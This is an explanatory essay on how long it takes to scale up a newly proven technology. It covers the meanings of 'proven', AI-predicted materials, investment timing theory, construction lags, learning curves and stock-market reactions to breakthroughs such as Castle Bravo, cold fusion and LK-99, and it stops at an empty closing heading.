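# How capital markets and large firms respond to a proven breakthrough technology, and how fast it can be scaled up

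## What it means for a technology to be proven, and what remains to be done

New technologies reach the economy in two stages. First, researchers find out whether an idea works at all. Then firms turn a working unit into a product and increase output to an amount that matters to the economy. This second stage, called scale-up, has taken a few years for some technologies and several decades for others. Interest in why the time varies has grown as private companies try to build fusion power plants and as AI systems begin to propose new materials, chemical reactions and devices.

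Once a device is proven, how long firms take to build it in quantity and what sets the pace depend a lot on what "proven" means. Engineers, investors and officials use the word for at least four different achievements.

### Four senses of "proven"

Fusion is proven in the weakest sense, which is that the physics works. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, reached ignition in 2022, meaning that fusion reactions in its fuel gave off enough heat to keep themselves going. But *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), an essay from the US think tank Institute for Progress, points out that the facility exists mainly for nuclear weapons research and that nobody had yet built a fusion reactor that produces net power.

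In the second sense, a complete device works. Nuclear fission illustrates how far apart the two senses can be. Chicago Pile-1, the first artificial reactor, produced half a watt in 1942. It showed that a chain reaction was possible, but it was useless as a power source. Nine years later, the Experimental Breeder Reactor-I generated about 100,000 watts of electricity.

A technology is proven in a third sense when people can make the device repeatedly. Magic-angle graphene does not meet this standard yet. The material consists of one-atom-thick sheets of carbon, stacked with a twist of about 1.1 degrees, and at very low temperatures it can carry current without resistance. Physicists have long made samples by hand under a microscope, where a small slip ruins the piece. In December 2026 a Chinese team reported that a robot could do the stacking. According to Global Times' *China achieves ‘AI-made’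 quantum heterostructures*, the team attempted 44 transfers, measured 16 devices after screening, and found that nine superconducted. That yield is good for a laboratory but far short of what a factory needs. The US Department of Defense grades "manufacturing readiness" on a separate scale, on which a product must pass through a pilot production line, with a stable supply chain, before low-rate and then full-rate production.

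Finally, "proven" can mean that the device makes money. At least in energy, finding buyers seems to be harder than making a technology work. The best count is in the International Energy Agency's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), which reports that about 115 of the 640 energy technologies the agency tracks are on sale but are not widely used. Almost 80 of those had reached the market more than five years earlier. Around 40% of the technologies that were not yet on the market in 2020 have since moved up at least one step in maturity, compared with only 20% of those already on sale.

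NASA developed a nine-step scale of "technology readiness levels", and the US Government Accountability Office, in *Appendix VIII* of a technology assessment, reserves "proven" for level nine, where a product has operated successfully in its intended environment. The scale measures the technology's maturity but not its market adoption, so the Bipartisan Policy Center judges it a poor fit for some private funders in *A Modern Framework for Energy Technology Maturity*. A looser definition is more useful for studying how fast a technology can be scaled up. Under this definition, a technology is proven once somebody has shown its central effect in a working device, even if the device is not yet cheap, reliable or mass-produced. The remaining work includes manufacturing it repeatably and making a profit.

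### When the invention is only a calculation

An invention can also exist only as a design. As a student in Vienna, the physicist Mario Krenn could not find a way to arrange the equipment for a quantum experiment, so he left a program searching for one overnight. By morning, according to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, it had produced a file with a proposed solution. Such a design counts as proven only after somebody builds it and measures the result.

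Materials science shows most clearly how much can go wrong between predicting a material and making it. GNoME, a Google DeepMind project, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time of publication, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). Laboratories can have tried only a small fraction of the rest, so these figures don't give a success rate. Measuring one requires trying to make the compounds on a given list. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable. Most did not form as predicted. In some, atoms of different elements mixed on sites that the calculation had kept apart, while others separated into several known compounds.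 Three new compounds formed in a predicted structure, and a fourth sample formed a new structure that differed from the predicted one.

The odds of making a predicted compound vary with the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within one well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15. The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, first reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, and its researchers later corrected this to 36 of 57, counting partly disordered versions of a target as successes. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a material somebody has made, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

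Many predictions fail before they reach a laboratory. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started from 894 materials that earlier work had reported as stable. Removing duplicates, known compounds and some that are hard to model left 603. Comparing those against a fuller set of competing compounds left 298, and stricter calculations left 109, of which the team recommends 25 for synthesis. A predicted material may also have no workable recipe. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the start-up Discovered Materials, asked seven leading AI models to find new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips and to write a recipe for each. The models found more than 500 by calculation, but an AI grader using a rubric written by human experts judged only one recipe plausible.

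But the physical test need not take long. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, made 7 of 16 predicted materials in three days, although Di Gianluca and colleagues note that six of the seven were already known. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reports that engineers have made and measured AI-designed parts for chips that run on light, including a mirror about 11 micrometres long that reflects up to 98.5% of incoming light.

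Two chemistry projects show how quickly an AI's proposals can be tested and why they need to be. In the first, GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant to a reaction that drug chemists use. Molecule.one's robotic laboratory then ran 10,080 reactions, and the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists repeated the work by hand and saw an improvement in 11 of 14 cases. The project took three months. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) also reports that the experiments disproved one of the model's four proposals, and that the result does not establish that the method works under manufacturing conditions. In the second project, by Molecule.one and Google, the first 384 planned experiments went wrong because two ingredients were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen. According to UA.News' *Google and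 Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, 37 of the next 96 attempts worked, and then six of a final seven. Molecule.one says the whole project took 31 days.

The delay between designing a technology and proving it depends mostly on its physical size. A pinch of powder can be proven in days, while demonstrating a power plant requires building one.

### From demonstration to mass use

Once a device has worked, seven kinds of task stand between it and mass use.

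| Step | What happens | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Investors or governments commit money | Some sign that the device works; cautious investors wait for more |
| Engineering design | Engineers turn the first unit into something a factory can make | Test results from the first unit |
| Permits | Regulators approve the product, the site or the grid connection | A design settled enough to judge |
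| Suppliers | Other firms expand their output of components | Orders, or confidence that orders will come |
| Factories | Builders put up the plant, then engineers install and tune the production line | Money, a site and a fairly stable design |
| Staff | Firms hire and train workers | Very little; training can overlap with construction |
| Customers | Buyers sign contracts, then learn to trust the product | Contracts can come early; trust needs working units |

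Most of the money goes on capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as factories, machines and power plants. Lead times, the periods between ordering a plant, machine or component and being able to use it, account for most of the waiting.

Lead times add up when steps run one after another, but when the steps overlap, the total shrinks towards the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on each other. For example, if a factory takes 24 months to build, a component supplier takes 18 months to expand, and a workforce takes 12 months to train, doing all three at once takes two years instead of four and a half.

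*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Retooling an existing factory to make a different product can take 6 to 10 months in the United States. Denain and Rivière expect that workers can be trained while a factory is being built, because most factory jobs need no advanced skills. Component makers can expand at the same time, but precision reducers, the gear units that lower a motor's speed to increase its force at a robot's joints, could be a bottleneck.

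A firm that orders machines before its design has settled may have to scrap them, so its willingness to run steps in parallel depends partly on how much money it is willing to waste. Planning a step early costs less than building early. Commonwealth Fusion Systems had a location and a target date in the early 2030s for its first commercial plant before its demonstration machine had run, though construction still depended on the demonstration's success (Fortune, 2026).

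Other steps are hard to overlap. Finance tends to come in stages. In fusion, Columbia Engineering's *Betting on Fusion* describes governments paying first, then wealthy families, then venture capital firms once the biggest risks had fallen. Customers take even longer. IEA analysts argue that users, regulators and financiers all have to build up experience with a product that at first often costs far more than its rivals. In electricity networks, rules that forbid any risk to supply also keep out proven equipment that would improve it, and more money does little to shorten this kind of delay.

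### Measuring the pace

Two numbers describe how fast output grows. The annual multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. The doubling time is the time in which output, or installed capacity, doubles at its current growth rate. To convert one into the other, call the multiplier *m*. After *t* years output has grown by a factor of *m* to the power *t*. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives:

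doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(annual multiplier)

Denain and Rivière collected multipliers for several kinds of production. The table converts four of them and also shows how long output would take to grow a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, at each rate.

| Annual multiplier | Where it occurred | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | US fighter planes before the wartime surge | 37 months | 31 years |
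| 1.7 | US and EU artillery shells during the war in Ukraine | 16 months | 13 years |
| 2.8 | US fighter planes in the Second World War | 8 months | 7 years |
| 4.65 | US synthetic rubber in the Second World War | 5 months | 4.5 years |

The last column is only arithmetic and assumes that the rate stays constant. Still, it shows that the time required depends heavily on the multiplier. Scale-up would take a generation at 1.25 but only a single term of government at 4.65.

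Early growth rates are a poor guide to later ones. Manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. If that trend continued, they would make about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust this projection because a few hundred extra robots can double a tiny total, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. They also estimate that the world's current output of precision reducers would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Production would reach that limit in two and a half years at the current growth rate, although they expect suppliers to raise it. By comparison, production of robotic arms, an established product, is 570,000 a year and doubles about every eight years.

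A single machine's performance can mislead in the same way. Between Chicago Pile-1 in 1942 and the first submarine reactors in 1954, reactor power rose 20-million-fold, or about fourfold every year. IFP points out that a machine that barely works has to get thousands or millions of times better before it is useful. Such rapid early growth is normal for technologies that succeed, and investors can learn little from it about how many units firms will be building ten years later.

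### Two expectations

One of two competing expectations is that capital and effort can compress scale-up to a few years. People who hold it point to crash programmes such as the Manhattan Project, and to how many of the steps above can run in parallel if cost is not a constraint. Denain and Rivière, for example, think that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

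The other expectation is that scale-up will take decades, however much anyone spends, because of physical and institutional delays. In *Innovation needs in the Sustainable Development Scenario*, the IEA notes that solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and LEDs, which all succeeded, took 10 to 30 years to go from first prototype to commercialisation. Only 3% of the technologies in its current survey moved up two levels of maturity in five years.

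These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they are measured from different starting points. The IEA's 10 to 30 years begin with a prototype and end about where mass production begins. Denain and Rivière start with a capable robot, factories that already make similar machines, and buyers who want as many as they can get. The remaining disagreement is over how fast a technology can scale up when it has just been shown to work, has no industry behind it, and attracts almost unlimited money. Expecting it to scale up fast assumes that money can shorten the slowest step. If that step is a regulator's review, or the years of operation it takes to learn whether a machine wears out, extra billions may save very little time.

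## What economic theory says about the speed of investment

Before a proven device reaches mass production, firms take time to commit money and more time to turn that money into working factories. A successful demonstration mostly shortens the time they take to commit. How soon the factories are working depends on construction times, the cost of hurrying, and how fast a new industry can pay for its own growth.

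### Why investors wait for proof

A simple investment rule is to build a plant whenever it would be worth more than it costs. The rule fails when the investor can't get the money back, as with a half-finished power station that nobody wants to buy. An investor who waits can still build later, and avoids a loss if the news is bad.

Suppose a plant costs $100 million, and within a year everyone will know whether it is worth $200 million or $40 million, with even odds. Building today gains $20 million on average. An investor who waits will build only if the plant is worth $200 million, which gains $100 million half the time, or $50 million on average. At an interest rate of 4%, that $50 million is worth about $48 million today. If we ignore the revenue lost during the year, waiting is better, even though building today is profitable on average.

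Economists call this the option value of waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) derived a formula for it and found that, under reasonable assumptions, it may be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave the standard account in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In their basic model a finished project is worth V, which drifts up and down unpredictably, and costs I, which the investor can't recover. The investor should build once

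V > I · β/(β − 1)

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

Here r is the interest rate, and σ is the volatility of V (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes). The term δ is the share of V that the investor gives up by waiting a year, for example in lost revenue.

The formula comes from comparing the option with the project. While the investor waits, the option to build is worth some constant times V to the power β. At the right moment to build, the option must be worth exactly V − I, and a small rise in V must add as much to the option's value as to the project's. Otherwise the investor could gain by moving slightly earlier or later. These two conditions fix the value at which to build. With r and δ both at 4%, the results are:

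| Volatility σ | β | Value needed before building |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 times cost |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 times cost |
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 times cost |

At 40% volatility, a company would postpone a project that costs $1 billion and is worth $2.5 billion, but at 20% it would go ahead. A demonstration can therefore trigger investment by making the estimate of a project's worth more reliable, even if the estimate doesn't rise. Few managers solve the equation behind this result, but simulations suggest that they lose little by using a fixed rule, such as requiring an unusually high rate of return.

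Proving that a technology works lowers the hurdle for investment only as far as it removes doubts that matter to investors. A working fusion reactor would settle some technical questions, but the owner of a power plant would still face uncertainty about electricity prices and regulation.

The formula also assumes that news about V arrives whether or not anyone invests. But someone usually has to build a new machine to find out whether it works, and if every investor waits for someone else to build it, nobody finds out. This may be why governments and wealthy families paid for fusion before venture capital firms did.

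### Rivals and the cost of waiting

Investors lose little by waiting only if the opportunity will still be there later. If the investor in the first row of the table gave up 10% of the project's value for each year of delay, instead of 4%, the hurdle would fall from 3.7 times cost to 2 times cost, with volatility still at 40%. The risk that a rival will move first lowers the hurdle in a similar way.

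Competition can remove almost all of the option value of waiting to invest. In *Option Exercise Games*, Grenadier (2002) modelled several firms choosing when to invest in the same market, each taking the others' plans into account. The firms invested when the project was worth barely more than it cost.

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, studied the extreme case, in which the first investor takes everything. Each investor knows its own cost but not its rivals' costs. If costs are spread evenly up to some maximum, an investor with n rivals should move when the value reaches about

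(n × own cost + maximum cost) / (n + 1)

An investor with a cost of 50 and no rivals should wait until the project is worth 75 or 90, depending on which of two sets of assumptions is used for the upward drift in the project's value and the risk that the opportunity expires. In a market where investors' costs range from 50 to 80, the same investor should invest at about 60 if it has two rivals and at about 53 if it has nine.

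Anderson and colleagues then tested the theory on 72 people, who watched a value rise and fall on a screen and pressed a key to invest. The opportunity could vanish at any moment, and players kept a share of their profits. When they played alone, they invested at a median value of about 80 in one setting and 87 in the other. In groups of three, the median was 66 or 67, just above the average cost of 65, and the player with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time. Most lone players also invested earlier than was optimal in theory, which suggests that people may wait less than the option formula implies even without rivals.

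Few real markets are winner-take-all. A patent may give the first firm nearly everything, but the second company to build a fusion plant could still sell electricity. Latecomers can also learn from a pioneer's mistakes, and if that advantage is large enough, each firm waits for another to go first. Rivalry should therefore speed up investment most where the first firm can claim something scarce, such as a patent, a good site or a supplier's whole output.

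### Why firms expand gradually

A firm that has decided to invest still takes time to expand, because new machines interrupt production, managers have to train people to use them, and the firm can only hire so fast. Economists call these adjustment costs, and usually assume that they rise with the square of the pace. If a firm adds a fraction x to its capital in a year, the cost is (γ/2)x² as a share of its existing capital, where γ measures how hard it is to expand. Expanding twice as fast then quadruples the annual cost, so it pays to spread the work over several years.

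A firm's best rate of expansion depends on Tobin's q, the ratio of the market value of its capital to the cost of replacing it. At a q of 2, investors value a dollar's worth of machinery at two dollars. The firm gains by adding machines faster until the extra cost of speeding up equals the one-dollar difference. In the simplest version of the theory, each extra unit of q raises yearly investment by 1/γ of the capital stock, where γ measures how steeply costs rise as the firm expands faster.

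Investment responds only weakly to q in the data. *Investment Functions with q in the Presence of Unobserved Persistent Shocks* (Kim, Song and Wang, 2026) estimates the response for 16,256 listed US firms from 1975 to 2021. After correcting for errors in measuring q and for lasting changes in firms' circumstances that the data do not show, it finds that one extra unit of q raised yearly capital expenditure by 1.7% of a firm's physical capital. For the median firm, with about $101 million of plant and equipment, that is $1.72 million a year. Even if q jumped from 1 to 5, a huge revaluation, the firm's extra spending each year would be only about 7% of its plant and equipment.

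Taken literally, a slope of 0.017 implies a γ of about 59. A firm that expanded by 10% in a year would then lose an amount equal to 29% of its capital to disruption, which is hard to believe. *Intangible Capital and the Investment-q Relation* (Peters and Taylor, 2014) traces part of the problem to accounting. Companies book research as an expense, so the knowledge it creates rarely appears among their assets. When Peters and Taylor counted research and some spending on marketing, training and organisation as investment, the implied adjustment costs fell by 35–68%. Kim and colleagues also found a much larger slope, 0.091, for total investment. With that slope, the loss from expanding by 10% in a year is about 5.5% of capital.

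These numbers come mostly from ordinary years, when q moves for many reasons that have little to do with new products, so they may understate the response to a breakthrough. Kim and colleagues note that better technology can itself make expansion cheaper. Still, their results suggest that a surge in share prices would not produce an equally large surge in factory building. They also found that, after their corrections, a firm's cash flow no longer predicted its investment, even among firms that seemed short of finance. Firms with more debt did invest less. A lack of ready cash is therefore probably not what holds back expansion at most listed companies, though it may hold back a start-up with no revenue.

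### Construction time and the price of speed

Adjustment costs make fast expansion expensive. Construction also causes a delay that a firm can't avoid by paying a little more. This delay is central to Kydland and Prescott's model of US business cycles in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982), where new productive capital takes more than one quarter to finish. *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* adds a planning phase to the model. In this version, projects take four periods and use few resources in the first. Investment statistics could therefore look flat for months after a breakthrough while firms were already designing plants.

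*The Facts About Time* (Brooks, 2000) collected construction histories of new plants from newspapers and trade journals and found an average lead time of about two years in most industries. Lead times were the same in booms and recessions, and only 9% of firms delayed or abandoned their plans. Larger projects generally took no longer than small ones. A rich investor can therefore build a bigger plant, or ten plants at once, in about the time it takes to build one small plant.

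*K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) finds that the time to build projects in India varies widely and depends partly on what firms do. For large projects such as steel plants and airport terminals, the median is 2.5 years, but one in ten takes a decade or more. Long delays matter most for a product with many suppliers. If a product needs ten new plants, and each has a one-in-ten chance of taking a decade or more, the chance that at least one does is 65%, assuming the delays are independent.

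Planning a US commercial building adds about a year and a half to the total, roughly as long as construction takes. Developers drop nearly half of the projects before breaking ground, so early plans for a new technology are a poor guide to how much capacity will be built. Brooks counted far fewer cancellations, probably because a firm that has announced a plant in the newspapers has already done much of its planning.

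Firms can also speed up development by spending more. In the 1960s the economist F. M. Scherer described a trade-off between a project's time and its cost, and Edwin Mansfield later estimated this trade-off for individual industrial innovations. Scherer gave several reasons why speed costs more. Each extra engineer adds less than the one before. Starting a step before the previous one has finished leads to mistakes and rework. And a team in a hurry has to try several approaches at once, although it will use only one.

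Trying approaches in parallel can save a lot of time. Suppose each approach takes a year to test and has a one-in-three chance of working. Testing them one at a time until one works takes three years and three tests on average. Testing five at once means paying for all five, but gives an 87% chance of finding at least one that works within the year.

Economists usually express the trade-off between time and cost as an elasticity, the percentage rise in cost for each 1% cut in time. With a constant elasticity of 2, an eight-year programme costing $2 billion would cost $8 billion in four years and $32 billion in two. Real elasticities differ between projects, and none can stay constant as time is cut further, because every project has a minimum duration that no budget can reduce. A commercial firm will pay to finish sooner until saving another year would cost more than the profit from being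 a year earlier. A government at war may value that year far more highly than a firm would.

### Learning curves

The first units of a new product are usually expensive, and firms learn to make it more cheaply by making more of it. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. This percentage is called the learning rate. If the first unit costs C, the xth unit costs C·x^(−b), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b).

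Suppose the first power plant of a new kind costs $10 billion, and later ones must cost $2.5 billion to compete with existing plants. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost falls to that level after the number of plants built has doubled 6.2 times, to 74. Those 74 plants would cost about $265 billion in total, $80 billion more than 74 competing plants, and somebody has to pay the difference before the technology can compete. At a learning rate of 10%, it would take about 9,000 plants to reach the same cost.

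How long 6.2 doublings take depends on how fast production grows. Production of US fighter planes doubled every 8 months during the Second World War surge and every 37 months before it. At those rates, 6.2 doublings would take about four years and 19 years respectively. Small products can go through these doublings faster, because a factory can make thousands of them in the time it takes to build one power station. But learning curves are risky to extrapolate, because outside research and cheaper materials also lower costs, and nobody knows the learning rate of a product that has only been built once.

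Learning also gives manufacturers a reason to invest early, so that their costs fall before their rivals' do, but it gives buyers a reason to wait for lower prices.

### When capacity pays for more capacity

A small model shows how construction time and reinvestment combine. Suppose an industry has capacity K and earns enough from each unit of it to order *a* new units a year. Each order takes L years to build, so the capacity that opens today depends on what the industry could afford L years ago:

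dK/dt = a·K(t − L)

If capacity grows at a steady rate g, so that K is proportional to e^(gt), this becomes

g = a·e^(−gL)

The rate *g* appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer has to find it by trial and error. The table uses a value of 1 per year for *a*, so each factory earns just enough each year to buy another factory.

| Construction lag L | Growth rate g | Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
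|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.7 | 0.7 years | 7 years |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.8 | 1.2 years | 12 years |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 1.5 | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| 4 years | 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.3 years | 23 years |

A four-year lag more than triples the doubling time, but growth remains exponential. Capacity still doubles in less time than it takes to build a single factory, because many factories are under construction at once. The lag also sets no upper limit on the growth rate g. With a two-year lag, raising *a* from 1 to 10 cuts the doubling time from 1.6 years to 0.6. But this tenfold increase in reinvestment multiplies g by only 2.6, and each further increase in g requires more additional reinvestment than the last.

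In most industries, a factory earns far less each year than a new one costs. If a power plant takes ten years to earn back its cost, *a* is 0.1, and capacity doubles in 6.9 years with no lag or 9.3 years with a four-year lag. More money would speed up such an industry's growth much more than faster construction would. Matching the wartime growth of fighter plane production, which multiplied by 2.8 a year, would require an *a* of 2.9 with a one-year lag, meaning that each unit of capacity would have to pay for 2.9 new units every year. An industry can hardly do that out of its own earnings, so it needs outside money or existing factories to convert.

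*An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (Mercure, 2013) derives the same equation by treating machines as a population with births and deaths. It also lets factories wear out. If they last 20 years on average, the doubling time with a two-year lag rises from 1.6 years to 1.8. The paper then simplifies the equation into two cases. For small products such as cars, the building delay is short and the rate of reinvestment determines how fast production grows. For large systems with long delays and plenty of income, the time to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) is roughly the construction delay. The second case is only an approximation, since at *a* = 10 and L = 2 the exact solution gives 0.9 years, less than half the delay.

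The model leaves out finance from investors, who can pay for plants long before the industry earns anything. With *a* at 1 and a two-year lag, an industry that funds new plants only from its earnings takes almost 11 years to grow from one plant to a hundred. Investors who ordered a hundred plants on the first day could have them in two years, if suppliers could deliver the parts.

That condition is the model's most optimistic assumption. It treats steel, specialised components and skilled workers as available in any quantity, even though suppliers also need time to build capacity. Estimates that account for these links between industries appear later, with the forecasts for AI-derived inventions. The equation also applies only once a product's design is settled, which can take a long time, and Mercure gives fusion power as an example.

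Finally, the model assumes that customers buy everything the factories make. Mercure thinks growth limited only by supply almost never lasts long, with wartime production as a possible exception. When a product replaces something older, growth may be limited by how long the old equipment lasts. Power plants take one to seven years to build and last 20 to 80 years, with an average of about 50, according to Mercure (2012), *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes*. If electricity demand is flat and owners run every plant until it wears out, only about 2% of capacity needs replacing each year, however fast factories can make the new kind. Owners would scrap plants sooner if building and running a new one cost less than running the old one.

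## How stock markets have reacted to technological breakthroughs

Traders can change the price of a company's shares in minutes, while a new factory takes about two years to build. Share prices are therefore the earliest public sign of what investors think a breakthrough is worth. To estimate that value, researchers have to separate the breakthrough's effect on prices from everything else that moves the market.

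### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return expected without it. The researcher takes a period of ordinary trading before the news and measures how the share usually moves with the market. That relationship predicts what the share should have earned when the news arrived. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + β·Rₘ)

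Here R is the share's return and Rₘ is the market's. α is what the share usually earns when the market is flat, and β (beta) is how many per cent it usually moves when the market moves 1%. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.5, and the share rises 10% on a day when the market rises 2%. The predicted return is 3%, so the abnormal return is 7%. If abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 2%, a 7% abnormal return is unlikely to be due to chance.

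The abnormal return depends on how surprising the news is as well as how important it is. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $100 if its device works and $20 if it fails. If investors already think success is 90% likely, the shares cost $92 and success raises the price by only 9%. If they think it is 10% likely, the shares cost $28 and success more than triples the price. A widely expected demonstration could therefore be very valuable and still hardly raise share prices.

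### Alchian and the hydrogen bomb

In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, carried out one of the earliest event studies to find out which metal fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. The answer was secret and his colleagues wouldn't tell him, so he looked up the makers of lithium, beryllium, thorium and other candidates in a government yearbook, then asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Only Lithium Corporation of America's had soared. RAND suppressed his paper within days, and no copy survives.

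Newhard repeated the study in *The stock market speaks* (2014), using prices from the Wall Street Journal's archive. The event studied was Castle Bravo, a test on 1 March 1954 of the first American hydrogen bomb to use solid lithium fuel.

| Company or index | Candidate metal | Return in March 1954 | Return in all of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | 28% | 461% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | 20% | 62% |
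| American Smelting | Thallium | 15% | 61% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | −5% | 64% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | None | 2.3% | 43% |

Lithium Corporation closed at $8.875 on the last trading day before the test. The price barely moved for several days after the test, because officials had announced only an "atomic device". It reached $11 on 12 March. Two days later the New York Times reported that the device was a hydrogen bomb, and by 23 March the shares were at $13.125, up 48% in just over three weeks. They ended the month at $11.375.

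About half a century later, Alchian recalled that the price had climbed from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test, and had then steadied. In Newhard's data, however, the shares began 1953 at $5.25, fell to a low of $3.50 in September, and ended the year at $5.125. The sustained rise started in January 1954 and continued long after the test, to $28.75 at the end of the year. Alchian was right that the shares rose before the test, but the increase, 73% in the two months before Castle Bravo, was later and smaller than he remembered.

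Newhard suggests that inside information may have caused the early rise. But the Wall Street Journal had reported on 28 January that lithium was the key to a new, cheaper hydrogen bomb, so some of the secret was already public. Civilian demand for lithium was also growing, and the company's profits in the first half of 1954 were almost double those of a year earlier, so the bomb can't explain the whole 461% rise. Newhard also left out two other lithium producers, whose wider range of products would have diluted any effect, so the comparison doesn't show whether lithium shares rose in general.

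Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, confirmed Alchian's finding with more rigorous tests, but the results depended somewhat on the period used to estimate normal returns. For example, Newhard's figures put the shares' gain in March at 28%. Almost all of that gain looks abnormal compared with 1953, when the price was roughly flat, but only about 11 percentage points do compared with the previous three months, when the shares gained an average of 17% a month.

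### False alarms

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, in a small cell with a palladium electrode. According to Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (1989), they said the cell's heat output was four times the power they supplied. Palladium had averaged $123 an ounce in 1988, according to *Palladium Price in 1989*. Its price rose in 10 of the 13 trading sessions after the announcement, and on 12 April the contract for June delivery closed at $173.65, the highest price in more than five years.

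In 1989, the palladium price moved with each laboratory's report on cold fusion. It collapsed on Friday 7 April as doubts spread, then recovered after Texas A&M and Georgia Tech said the following Monday that they had reproduced part of the result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fusion Tests Lift Palladium Prices to Highest Point Since ’83*. By early May, failed attempts to reproduce the result outnumbered successes. The official price peaked at $181.50 that year. It then collapsed and stayed near $100 for several years, according to LBMA's *Unobtanium the rise fall and future of palladium*, an account from the London precious-metals trade.

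Shares in EntreMed, a US biotechnology company, rose even faster, on news that had already been published. They closed at about $12 on a Friday in May 1998. That Sunday the New York Times ran an article on potential cancer drugs linked to the company, and on Monday the shares opened at $85 and closed near $52. They closed above $30 in each of the next three weeks, and other biotechnology shares rose as well. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Huberman and Regev, 2001) points out that the journal Nature and several newspapers, including the Times, had reported the research more than five months before the article.

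In July 2023 a Korean team claimed that LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. On 1 August shares in American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company that makes superconducting wire, rose by about 60%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morning Blast* (2023). The company had no stake in LK-99, and Dhaka Tribune's *American Superconductor up 121%* (2023) pointed out that a real room-temperature superconductor would have seriously damaged its business. The next day the shares fell by nearly 30% during trading, according to LongPort's *Overnight, it suddenly stalled! Defects in South Korean room-temperature superconductivity paper exposed* (2023).

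Korean shares swung for longer. Duksung, a company traders associated with superconductors, was up 24% on the morning of 8 August but ended the day down 29% after physicists at the University of Maryland declared that LK-99 was not a superconductor. Daum News' *Superconductor stocks in roller coaster in Korea amid breakthrough doubts* describes similar reversals at other firms that day.

On 16 August 2023 Nature reported that impurities explained the Korean superconductor results. Shares in Wonik PNE, a maker of battery chargers, had gained 77% since 21 July and fell 30% the next day. Seowon, a metals company, lost 29% and announced that its business had nothing to do with superconductors. But Shinsung Delta Tech, which makes battery materials, rose another 15% that day, to 4.5 times its July price, according to KED Global's *Korea's superconductor stocks plunge on Nature report* (2023).

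### Can markets tell a real breakthrough from a false one?

Judging by the size of the price change, stock markets apparently can't distinguish a real breakthrough from a false one in the first few days. Lithium Corporation gained 13% in the week after the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, much less than American Superconductor gained in a single day on the LK-99 superconductor claim, which later failed to replicate.

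A price rise can be reasonable even if the claim behind it turns out to be false. Suppose palladium costs $123 an ounce and would cost $600 if cold fusion were real. An investor who thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being true should value an ounce at 0.9 × $123 + 0.1 × $600, or about $171. That is close to the actual price on 12 April 1989, so traders could have bought palladium while believing the claim was probably false.

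Investors were worse at identifying who would benefit. Cold fusion, if real, might well have raised demand for palladium, but investors in American Superconductor bid up a company that LK-99 would have harmed had it worked. EntreMed's shareholders reacted to an article that contained nothing new.

Most prices corrected about as fast as scientists could repeat the experiment. That took around six weeks for cold fusion and less than four for LK-99, because many laboratories could try both cheaply. A claim about a new kind of power plant would be harder to check because no rival could build a copy in a month, so investors would have to rely on measurements taken at the original plant.

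A success rate can't be calculated from these cases. People remember them because prices moved so sharply, and nobody has collected the many claims, true and false, that investors ignored.

### Why shares can fall when a technology succeeds

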